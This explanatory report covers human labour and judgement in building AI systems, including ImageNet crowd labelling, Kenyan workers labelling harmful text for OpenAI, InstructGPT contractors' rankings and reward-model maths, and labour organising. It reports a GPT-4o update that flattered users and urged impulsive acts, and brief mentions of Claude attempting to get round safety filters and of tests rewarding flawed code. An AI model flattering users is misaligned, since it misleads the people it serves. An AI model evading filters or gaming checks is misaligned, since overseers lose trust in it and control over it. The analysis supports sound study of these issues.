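# Human labour and judgement in building and checking AI systems

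## The stages of building an AI system and the people who work on them

An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT learns from data by computation, but people choose the data, write and mark example answers, build the tests, and decide whether the finished model is fit to release. Some are engineers and researchers at the companies. Others are contractors paid to label or rate text, or doctors, lawyers and programmers hired for their professional knowledge. AI systems now do part of this work too, including some of the marking.

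Developers usually build a large model in the same order. They collect and filter data, run a long first training stage called pre-training, and then refine the model in several shorter stages called post-training. Testing, release and monitoring follow. The German news site heise reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* that an international panel of scientists had found that gains in ability come increasingly from post-training. Most of the rating and marking also happens during post-training.

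### From raw data to a model in use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, lists its training data as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. A crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, gathers the public part. The company then removes duplicates and sorts the remainder with classifiers. Outsiders learn little more than this. California now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data under twelve headings, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted one. According to the trade site PYMNTS, neither company names any datasets. Both list "human-generated training data" only as a broad category, so readers cannot trace that material to the people who wrote it.

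In **pre-training**, the model receives a passage of text and predicts what comes next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation slightly more likely. Over trillions of words, the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Nobody has to mark the model's predictions, because the next word in the passage is the right answer. People still have to keep the training systems running, and AI helps with that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the problem, and in about two hours Claude found the one debugging setting responsible. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

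A model fresh from pre-training continues text, which is different from answering questions. Ask it for a recipe and it may produce three more requests for recipes. **Fine-tuning on demonstrations** corrects this. The model trains on a further set of examples, each one a request paired with a good answer, and learns to imitate the answers. People can write these by hand, but models can also write the candidates and leave a marking scheme to pick among them. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer the same question and an automatic judge scores every answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must and must not contain, with points for each item. The score of answer *k* is

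score(*k*) = points that answer *k* earns ÷ maximum points available

so an answer with 15 points out of 20 scores 0.75. Answers below a cut-off drop out, and the best of the rest becomes the demonstration.

People have to check whether a filter for training examples selects well. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), which trains models to build 3D scenes by writing code, compared its filter with human judges in a double-blind test on a sample of attempts. The judges agreed with 87.2% of the filter's rejections, so by their standard about one in eight was a mistake. The filter caught 91.1% of the attempts that the judges found defective. The filter and the judges agreed only 77.3% of the time on which of two attempts at the same task was better. The filter was still useful, since one model scored 70.13 after training on filtered examples and 63.86 after training on unfiltered ones.

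The next stage uses **reinforcement learning**, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its early assistant InstructGPT, the score is based on people's preferences. Raters compare answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices and does the scoring. Anthropic still hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour.

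Some scores need no rater. If the developer already knows the answer to a sum, or has tests that a piece of code must pass, an automatic check can provide the score, which is called a **verifiable reward**. The check is easy to repeat, so a model can practise on a great many tasks, but people or other models must first produce the tasks and the checks. A pass or fail at the end also doesn't distinguish good habits from sloppy ones, since a coding agent (a model that works through a task by itself, running commands as it goes) can pass with either. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses this with criteria that people designed for the steps along the way, such as running a script that reproduces a bug or avoiding needless tool use. Agents that learned from attempts chosen with these criteria did better on tests than agents that learned from attempts chosen only because they passed.

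When no program can check an answer, developers can score it with a rubric. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), an AI judge applied yes-or-no criteria curated by experts for 402 requests, with an average of about seven criteria per request. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run, so the experts' time is the scarcer resource. Writing rubrics can also be automated. In *ARES* (2026), an AI selects suitable documents and drafts questions, answers and rubrics from them.

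Developers start testing a model before training ends, using snapshots taken along the way. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests in-house and had outside groups run others. Under its own safety policy, the company must decide whether a model has crossed certain thresholds of dangerous ability, and it cannot do this from test scores alone. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called these assessments "a function of vibes" but granted that most of the resulting decisions are good.

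Developers also decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing its large jump in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In November it released a single model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is available by application to organisations in biomedicine or cybersecurity.

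Developers keep monitoring a model once people are using it. Monitoring of Opus 5 inside Anthropic caught attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layering safeguards across training, release and monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

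| Stage | Who does the work, and what they decide | What AI does in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering data | Engineers and researchers decide which sources to use and what to throw out. Lawyers advise on what the company may copy. | Classifiers sort documents. Models generate part of the data. |
| Pre-training | Engineers write the code and run the hardware. Researchers decide the model's size and the mix of data, and whether to stop a run that is going wrong. | At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026. It also diagnoses crashes. |
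| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Contractors and hired experts write or correct answers. Researchers decide what a good answer looks like. | Models write candidate answers and automatic judges choose among them. People check samples. |
| Training on preferences | Raters decide which answer is better. Company staff write the instructions that raters follow. | A reward model learns the raters' choices and then scores far more answers than they could read. |
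| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or rubrics | Programmers write tasks and tests. Professionals decide what earns points in a rubric. | Programs run the tests and AI judges apply the rubrics. Models draft some of the tasks and rubrics. |
| Testing | Test writers decide what to measure. Company staff and outside testers decide what the results mean. | Models run many of the tests, including long simulated conversations, and mark the results. |
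| Release | Company leaders decide who gets the model and with which safeguards. | AI helps to prepare the evidence. The decision stays with people. |
| Monitoring in use | Safety staff decide what to flag and investigate the serious cases. | Classifiers scan traffic at a volume that no human team could read. |

### Labour and judgement

In these jobs, labour is time spent on work to a standard that someone has already set. A person who labels photographs under fixed instructions is doing labour, and so is a programmer who repairs a button that a colleague has reported broken. Judgement is deciding what the standard should be, or whether work meets it when no automatic check exists. Most jobs mix the two. For example, a rater following a ten-page guide is doing labour, but has to use judgement when the guide does not cover an answer.

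AI has moved into the labour before the judgement. Anthropic says its engineers supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method, and it still sees large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 the hours AI agents worked interactively at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one. They also found that hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise. The research group METR spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models at roughly twice the earlier pace, with about 80% of the current acceleration due to AI, as Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate is tentative, because different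 ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it concerns well-defined tasks, for which somebody has already set the standard.

When AI systems take over labour, they can also influence the judgements left to people. In a randomised trial that Anthropic reported in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour. The analysts formally made every decision, but they chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

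### Verification and specification

A **specification** is a statement of what a correct output must satisfy. **Verification** means establishing that an output meets the specification. People often say that somebody has "checked" an AI system when they could mean any of three things, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a library asks an AI model to write a program that calculates fines for late books. The fine is 20p a day, up to a maximum of £5. A librarian writes three tests, for books that are one, three and ten days late, and the program passes all of them. But it charges £8 for a book that is forty days late, because the program leaves out the maximum and none of the tests used a book late enough to reach it.

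*Is this output correct?* The output here is the program. If the library's written request included the £5 maximum, the program is wrong and the tests were too weak to reveal it. In that case, passing the tests was misleading evidence that the program met the specification.

*Is this system reliable across many outputs?* To learn how often the model that wrote the fines program writes correct programs, someone has to collect many of its programs and check them all properly. If 970 out of 1,000 are correct, a company can use that figure to help decide whether to buy the model, but the librarian can't use it to determine whether the fines program is among the other 30. The company could also learn little about the model's other programs from one flawless fines program.

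*Was the right thing specified?* Suppose the librarian also forgot to mention the maximum in the request. The program then meets its specification but still overcharges a borrower by £3. More tests based on the same request would not reveal the mistake. Somebody who knows the library's rules has to read the request and notice what is missing.

The same gap can do more harm in training, when the tests supply the reward. Only the tests affect the score, so a program without the maximum earns full marks whatever the developer intended, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like it.

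### What a check can cost

Checking work sometimes takes far less time and skill than doing it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a person with no skill at solving Sudokus can check a finished one in a couple of minutes. They make sure that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the grid matches the printed clues.

A long-term policy forecast is harder to check than a grid. One might claim, for example, that a new pension reform will raise employment among people in their sixties by 4% by 2050. To decide whether to believe the number, a reviewer has to go back to the data and weigh the same assumptions about health, wages and migration, which more or less means making a second forecast. Waiting until 2050 only partly helps, since nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the reform.

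AI's work ranges between these two. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks the available kinds of check. Programs that verify formal mathematical proofs are at the top. Physical experiments and tests that run code come below them, and human judgement is in the bottom band along with a model's own assessment. The makers of a system also may not publish what a checker needs. Of the 24 working systems the survey examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that another researcher would need to reproduce a run.

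## The people who labelled images for ImageNet and harmful text for OpenAI

To test a program that recognises animals in photographs, a researcher needs photographs in which somebody has already identified the animals. These identifications are the **ground truth**, the answers developers treat as correct when they train or test a system. Much of it comes from data workers, who are paid to label, write, rate or moderate data.

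### How ImageNet got its pictures

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers at Princeton University presented in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for each. To find candidates, they entered each category's synonyms into several image search engines (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009, *ImageNet*). Each query returned at most about a thousand pictures, so the team added words from the parent category ("whippet" also became "whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category.

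Most of the candidates were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the accuracy of image search at around 10%. For mammals, Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, gave an average of 26%, with 80% for bottlenose dolphins and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar. So somebody had to look at every picture, and Li worked out how long that would take if three people checked each one at two pictures a second:

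40,000 categories × 10,000 pictures × 3 people ÷ 2 per second = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

Li concluded that no graduate student would want the job. In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay people to do small tasks. Workers saw a page of candidate images with a definition of the category, and clicked on the images that fit. Some workers skipped the definition, so the team added a quiz on it. The definition mattered because a category's name could be misleading. For example, one WordNet entry for "keyboard" means a board for hanging keys. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, count 49,000 workers from 167 countries between 2007 and 2010. The 2009 paper covers 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the collection later grew to about 15 million images.

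### Combining the votes

Workers make mistakes and some ignore the instructions, so the team had several people judge each picture independently. Suppose three workers are each right 75% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right, or when exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.42 + 0.42 ≈ 0.84

So three mediocre judges together are right about 84% of the time, and five would reach about 90%.

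This only works if the workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all three mislabel the same quarter of the pictures, perhaps because those show Siamese cats that most people take for Burmese cats. Then the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as a single worker, and a hundred such workers would do no better. They would also agree with one another perfectly, so nobody could spot the problem by looking for disagreement.

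Deng and colleagues noticed that some categories need more votes than others. For each category they had at least ten workers vote on a first batch of pictures, and used the results to estimate how likely a picture was to be good after any given set of votes. For the remaining pictures they kept collecting votes until that likelihood passed a threshold. Their estimates for two categories were:

| Votes so far | Chance that the picture shows a cat | Chance that it shows a Burmese cat |
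|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |

These percentages seem to have been measured against the larger group's vote. If so, the method reduces the number of votes needed but can't correct a mistake that most of the ten workers share. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) lists two other ways to control quality: slipping in pictures with known answers to catch careless workers, and having workers grade each other.

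A separate group of people checked 80 ImageNet categories and judged 99.7% of the pictures correctly labelled. The organisers of a competition built on ImageNet reused the voting system. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), their paper on the competition, reports a recheck that found five errors, again giving an accuracy of 99.7%.

### Errors in the ground truth

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, got a much worse figure. They studied ten datasets commonly used to test models on images, text and sound. First they had a model predict each item's label without having trained on that item, and an algorithm flagged the items where the prediction clashed most strongly with the label. Then they showed flagged items to Mechanical Turk workers, five per item, who could choose the existing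 label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the existing label, the researchers counted an error.

In ImageNet, the algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 test pictures, and workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or 5.8% of the test set. Error rates across the ten datasets averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to an estimated 10.1% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). These are minimum figures because nobody rechecked the items the algorithm had passed. The human check was necessary because, on average, only 51% of the labels the algorithm flagged were wrong.

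The original check of ImageNet found 99.7% of labels correct, but a later check found 5.8% wrong. Part of the gap comes from the question the original workers answered, which was whether a picture contained the object. In 597 of the 2,916 errors, most of the later workers saw both the labelled object and another one, so the original label was a fair answer. In another 598, the later workers reached no majority. Without these two groups, 1,721 errors remain, or 3.4% of the labels checked, which is more than ten times the rate in the original check. The later workers probably found more errors because they were shown a rival label and sample pictures. A worker who sees only the definition of a Burmese cat has little reason to consider whether the cat in the picture is Siamese.

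The corrections are human judgements too, and Northcutt and colleagues found cases where all five workers agreed on a new label that was still wrong. Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on ImageNet. But on the mislabelled pictures, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. They had learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, and the standard test counted those mistakes as correct answers. Tests for language models also contain errors.

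### Labelling harmful text for OpenAI

In 2021 OpenAI commissioned people to label harmful text, which was riskier for the labellers than labelling pictures of cats. Its language model GPT-3 had learned from a vast amount of internet text and often produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. Cleaning the training data by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, so OpenAI wanted a filter instead. People would label a sample of passages, a model would learn from their labels, and that model would then screen ChatGPT's answers and the training data of later systems.

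*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the labellers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers labelled the passages in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child abuse, murder and torture in detail.

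Workers said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which left two to four minutes for each. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70, which would allow nearly eight minutes each. Perrigo reported take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while Sama said it was $1.46 to $3.74 and would not say which jobs reached the top of that range. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors.

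The job took judgement as well as endurance. One worker, labelling a story that began with a rape and later made the victim's consent ambiguous, asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw records no answer. Whatever label the worker chose became part of the ground truth for the filter.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a passage about abuse. They called the counselling rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse material without penalty. Four accounts can't show how common the harm was among three dozen people, but they are consistent, and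 the payslips support the lower pay figures.

Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. In a separate pilot, it had collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of which it had categorised as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Workers said their managers gave another reason for ending the work: TIME had just published an exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that the team objected to the cancellation because they relied on the job to feed their families.

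### Courts and unions

Richard Mathenge was one of the labellers, and TIME later profiled him. His *Data Workers Organizing* traces the African Content Moderators Union, which workers formed in 2023, to conditions at Sama in Nairobi. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reported that people who had moderated content for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT were making demands together.

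The lawsuits have mostly concerned moderators, who review what users post, rather than people who label training data. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that the moderators accuse Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse and intimidation and are claiming 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings. Meta has argued that it is not responsible for the conditions of workers another company hired. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the dispute was still going on in November 2026.

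Workers have had one clear success in a Kenyan court, which ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). But a union can't bargain over a contract that the client has ended. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

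Labellers in Kenya now have their own group, the Data Labelers Association, which wants employment contracts, fair pay, breaks and psychological support. It had about 800 members when Rojas covered it for the news agency AFP in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), he said that this work and a second job impersonating people in sexual chats led to insomnia, post-traumatic stress and damage to his marriage.

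In late November 2026 more than a hundred people joined the online launch of Data Workers United, which aims to connect such groups across countries. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that the organisers took inspiration from works councils at TikTok and two outsourcing firms in Germany, and from moderators' strikes in Spain. A participant asked how to organise where no community exists yet, which is difficult because many workers have signed agreements not to discuss their jobs.

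### Pay and secrecy today

Conditions are better in the United States than in Nairobi, but many US workers are still poor. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 in-depth interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. The union calculates that this comes to $22,620 a year, assuming work in all 52 weeks. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are a poor guide to US data workers as a whole.

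In the survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. People with the same gaps in their training are likely to make the same mistakes, and taking a majority vote among their labels does not remove those mistakes.

Pay by the task can be much lower. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms, told Rojas that a task pays 5 to 25 US cents. Fuentes also said a former employer had failed to pay about $900, but could not name the company because of a non-disclosure agreement. Kenyan labellers say Remotasks, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, cut them off in March 2024 without paying what it owed. Scale AI says it closed accounts that had broken its rules and paid for all completed tasks. Anthropic told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour. Rojas relies on individual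 testimony and company statements, which do not show how typical these cases are.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the companies rarely disclose who does the work. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, by Silva for the Dutch research group SOMO, uses press reports, union statements and company publications to identify firms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Silva found at least 30 and calls the list "likely incomplete". Fairwork, a research project that rates working conditions on digital platforms, had assessed only four of them, all of which scored below 5 out of 10. One of the 30, Appen, told SOMO that it has since introduced pay rates that match local minimum wages.

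Silva also describes how Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, about a year after US workers training Google's AI through the company won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The contract had brought in roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and nobody has shown that the pay rise was the cause. The workers had no say in the decision, and Google could move the work to other suppliers.

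### What models label now

Models can now do the original ImageNet task. Programs in the ImageNet competition got five guesses per picture, and their error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, according to Li and Deng. A person who took the same test got 5.1% wrong. OpenAI also intended from the start for its filter to take over from its labellers, since it could screen far more text than they could read.

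People still do the work that models do badly and produce data that does not exist yet. Labellers in Kenya have outlined wounds in crime-scene photographs so that an AI could learn to write autopsy reports. Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile, films her own housework as training material for robots. Platforms also recruit speakers of less common languages and pay experts in subjects such as biology far more than general labellers.

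*An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) reports on interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia so far. Most of them do general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in pictures for drones and self-driving cars, or annotating audio. These tasks usually pay A$6 a day or less. All ten said they were getting less work as AI improved, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. Ten people are too few to measure a trend, but their accounts fit what models can now do. Some Chinese platforms pay only after an assessor has approved the work, and the workers don't know whether the assessor is a person or an AI.

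## The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT

GPT-3 often ignored what a user asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this by training InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 contractors, who compared the quality of different replies. Which of two replies to an email is better often has no right answer, unlike whether a photograph shows a Burmese cat. Researchers had first tried reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summaries. With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended it to almost anything a customer might type.

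### Choosing and instructing the contractors

OpenAI found the contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and the data company Scale AI. Candidates for the training work took a screening test in which they flagged text that might upset people, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers had done the same flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time and whose written replies averaged 6 out of 7. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The cut-offs were soft and the final choice was subjective, but agreeing with the researchers improved a candidate's chances.

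The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer, for example, shouldn't assume that "football" means American football. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. When the three aims conflicted, OpenAI had contractors put helpfulness first as they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they later evaluated the finished models. The researchers answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The Sama worker who asked OpenAI about an ambiguous story seems not to have had one.

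Nineteen contractors filled in an anonymous survey about the job, and 17 of them agreed that the pay was fair. About half the team did not reply, and the client ran the survey, so the share of the whole team who thought the pay was fair may be lower.

### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

In the first of InstructGPT's three training steps, contractors wrote **demonstrations**, which were example answers for the model to imitate. They also had to write most of the requests, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions at the time. The median demonstration was 18 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

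For the rankings, a contractor saw four to nine answers to one request. The contractor gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. Ranking several answers at once saves time because four answers yield 6 comparisons between pairs and nine yield 36. These records of which answer a person judged better are called **preference data**. OpenAI used them to train a **reward model**, which predicts which answers people would prefer.

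In the **reinforcement learning** step, the model practised on customers' requests and the reward model scored its answers.

| Step | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | Contractors 11,295, customers 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 33,207 | Contractors 6,623, customers 26,584 | An order of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers only | Nothing |

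The first row overstates how much the contractors wrote, because OpenAI built several training examples from a single contractor-written instruction by combining it with different sample answers.

### How a ranking becomes a score

The reward model reads a request and an answer and produces a single number, *r*. Nobody tells it what the number should be. It only has to give higher numbers to the answers that people preferred, under this formula:

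P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. If the contractor did prefer A, the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is −ln(0.69), or about 0.37. Training reduces the loss by moving the two scores further apart. If the contractor preferred B, the loss is −ln(0.31), or about 1.17, and training adjusts the scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly.

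Only the differences between scores matter here, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Disagreement among contractors also affects the scores. If 69% of people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A scores 0.8 higher than B. If people split evenly, it is lowest when the two scores are equal. The reward model therefore treats two answers that everyone finds equally good the same way as two answers that each delight half the contractors and offend the other half.

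During reinforcement learning, the reward also includes a penalty for drifting away from the model trained on demonstrations:

reward = *r* − 0.02 × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability under the demonstration model)

The penalty takes about 0.09 points from an answer that has become 100 times more likely. Without it, the model could drift towards odd answers that score well only because the reward model's training data includes no similar answers that contractors rejected. Each model in this step produced 256,000 answers for the reward model to score, far more than 40 people could have ranked carefully.

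### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

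The contractors judged how well the models did what people asked, and the small model was better at this than the large one, though it did not know more. RLHF made models worse on several standard tests of reading and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text back into the training.

OpenAI also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the people marking it. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The same was true for requests that customers had originally sent to GPT-3.

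Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

### What disagreement between contractors means

**Annotator agreement** is how often two people who judge the same item independently give the same judgement. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the separate group, who had not taken the screening test, did so 77.3% of the time. These rates were close to or above the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

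Roughly one judgement in four therefore conflicts with a colleague's. One explanation is noise, such as tiredness or a missed line. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and each contractor independently picks it with probability *q*. Two contractors agree if both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.726, which gives *q* ≈ 0.84

In that case a contractor is right about five times in six, and a majority vote of three would be right 93% of the time. OpenAI mostly paid for one judgement per comparison to save money and relied on the reward model to average out the mistakes across many requests.

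Contractors can also disagree because they have different values. One may find a joke about religion funny while another finds it cruel, and neither is mistaken. A majority vote then only adopts the larger group's view. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text affects a minority group, the views of contractors from that group may deserve extra weight.

Unclear instructions can look like either of these. If the guide doesn't cover whether to rank a short answer above a thorough one, each contractor will make up their own rule, and a better guide would remove much of the disagreement.

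A researcher can test these explanations by asking the same person again after a week, checking whether the same people always take the same side, or rewriting the guide and measuring disagreement again. The training data alone can't separate the explanations because it has only one judgement per comparison. Contractors marked about 8% of the ranking prompts as ambiguous and about 8% as asking for opinions. Even if they had split evenly on all of these, that would explain only about 8 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement, so most of it probably came from ordinary requests.

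Disagreement also limits what a reward model can learn. OpenAI split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. They predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would.

### Whose preferences the model learned

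Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT was trained mostly to match their contractors' preferences and their own. Among the contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a degree. About 96% of the training data was in English. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled the hard cases. Customers also influenced the model, because their requests determined what it was trained on. OpenAI had drawn most of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

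The researchers do not claim that any of these groups was the right one to learn from, and they think it is impossible to train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once". They suggest that different groups might one day have models that reflect their own values, though somebody would still have to decide which groups to include.

Of all these people, the researchers probably had the most influence. They selected contractors partly for agreeing with them, and they decided that helpfulness should come before truthfulness in training. The contractors used judgement in every ranking, but they followed a standard OpenAI had set.

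### The flattering GPT-4o update

The InstructGPT contractors followed a guide and judged answers to other people's questions, whereas ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no guide and are judging replies to their own questions, where it is natural to reward a reply that feels good. In April 2025 OpenAI used these clicks as an additional reward signal in training an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

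OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights matter. In a made-up example, the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.2 and 0.9. If clicks count half as much as the main signal, the honest reply scores higher, by 1.1 to 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.2. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar happened, and that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The clicks probably contributed, but they are not proven to be the sole cause, because the update also contained other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

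Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, although they were mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". The trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because, like the training, it relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks, and if users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

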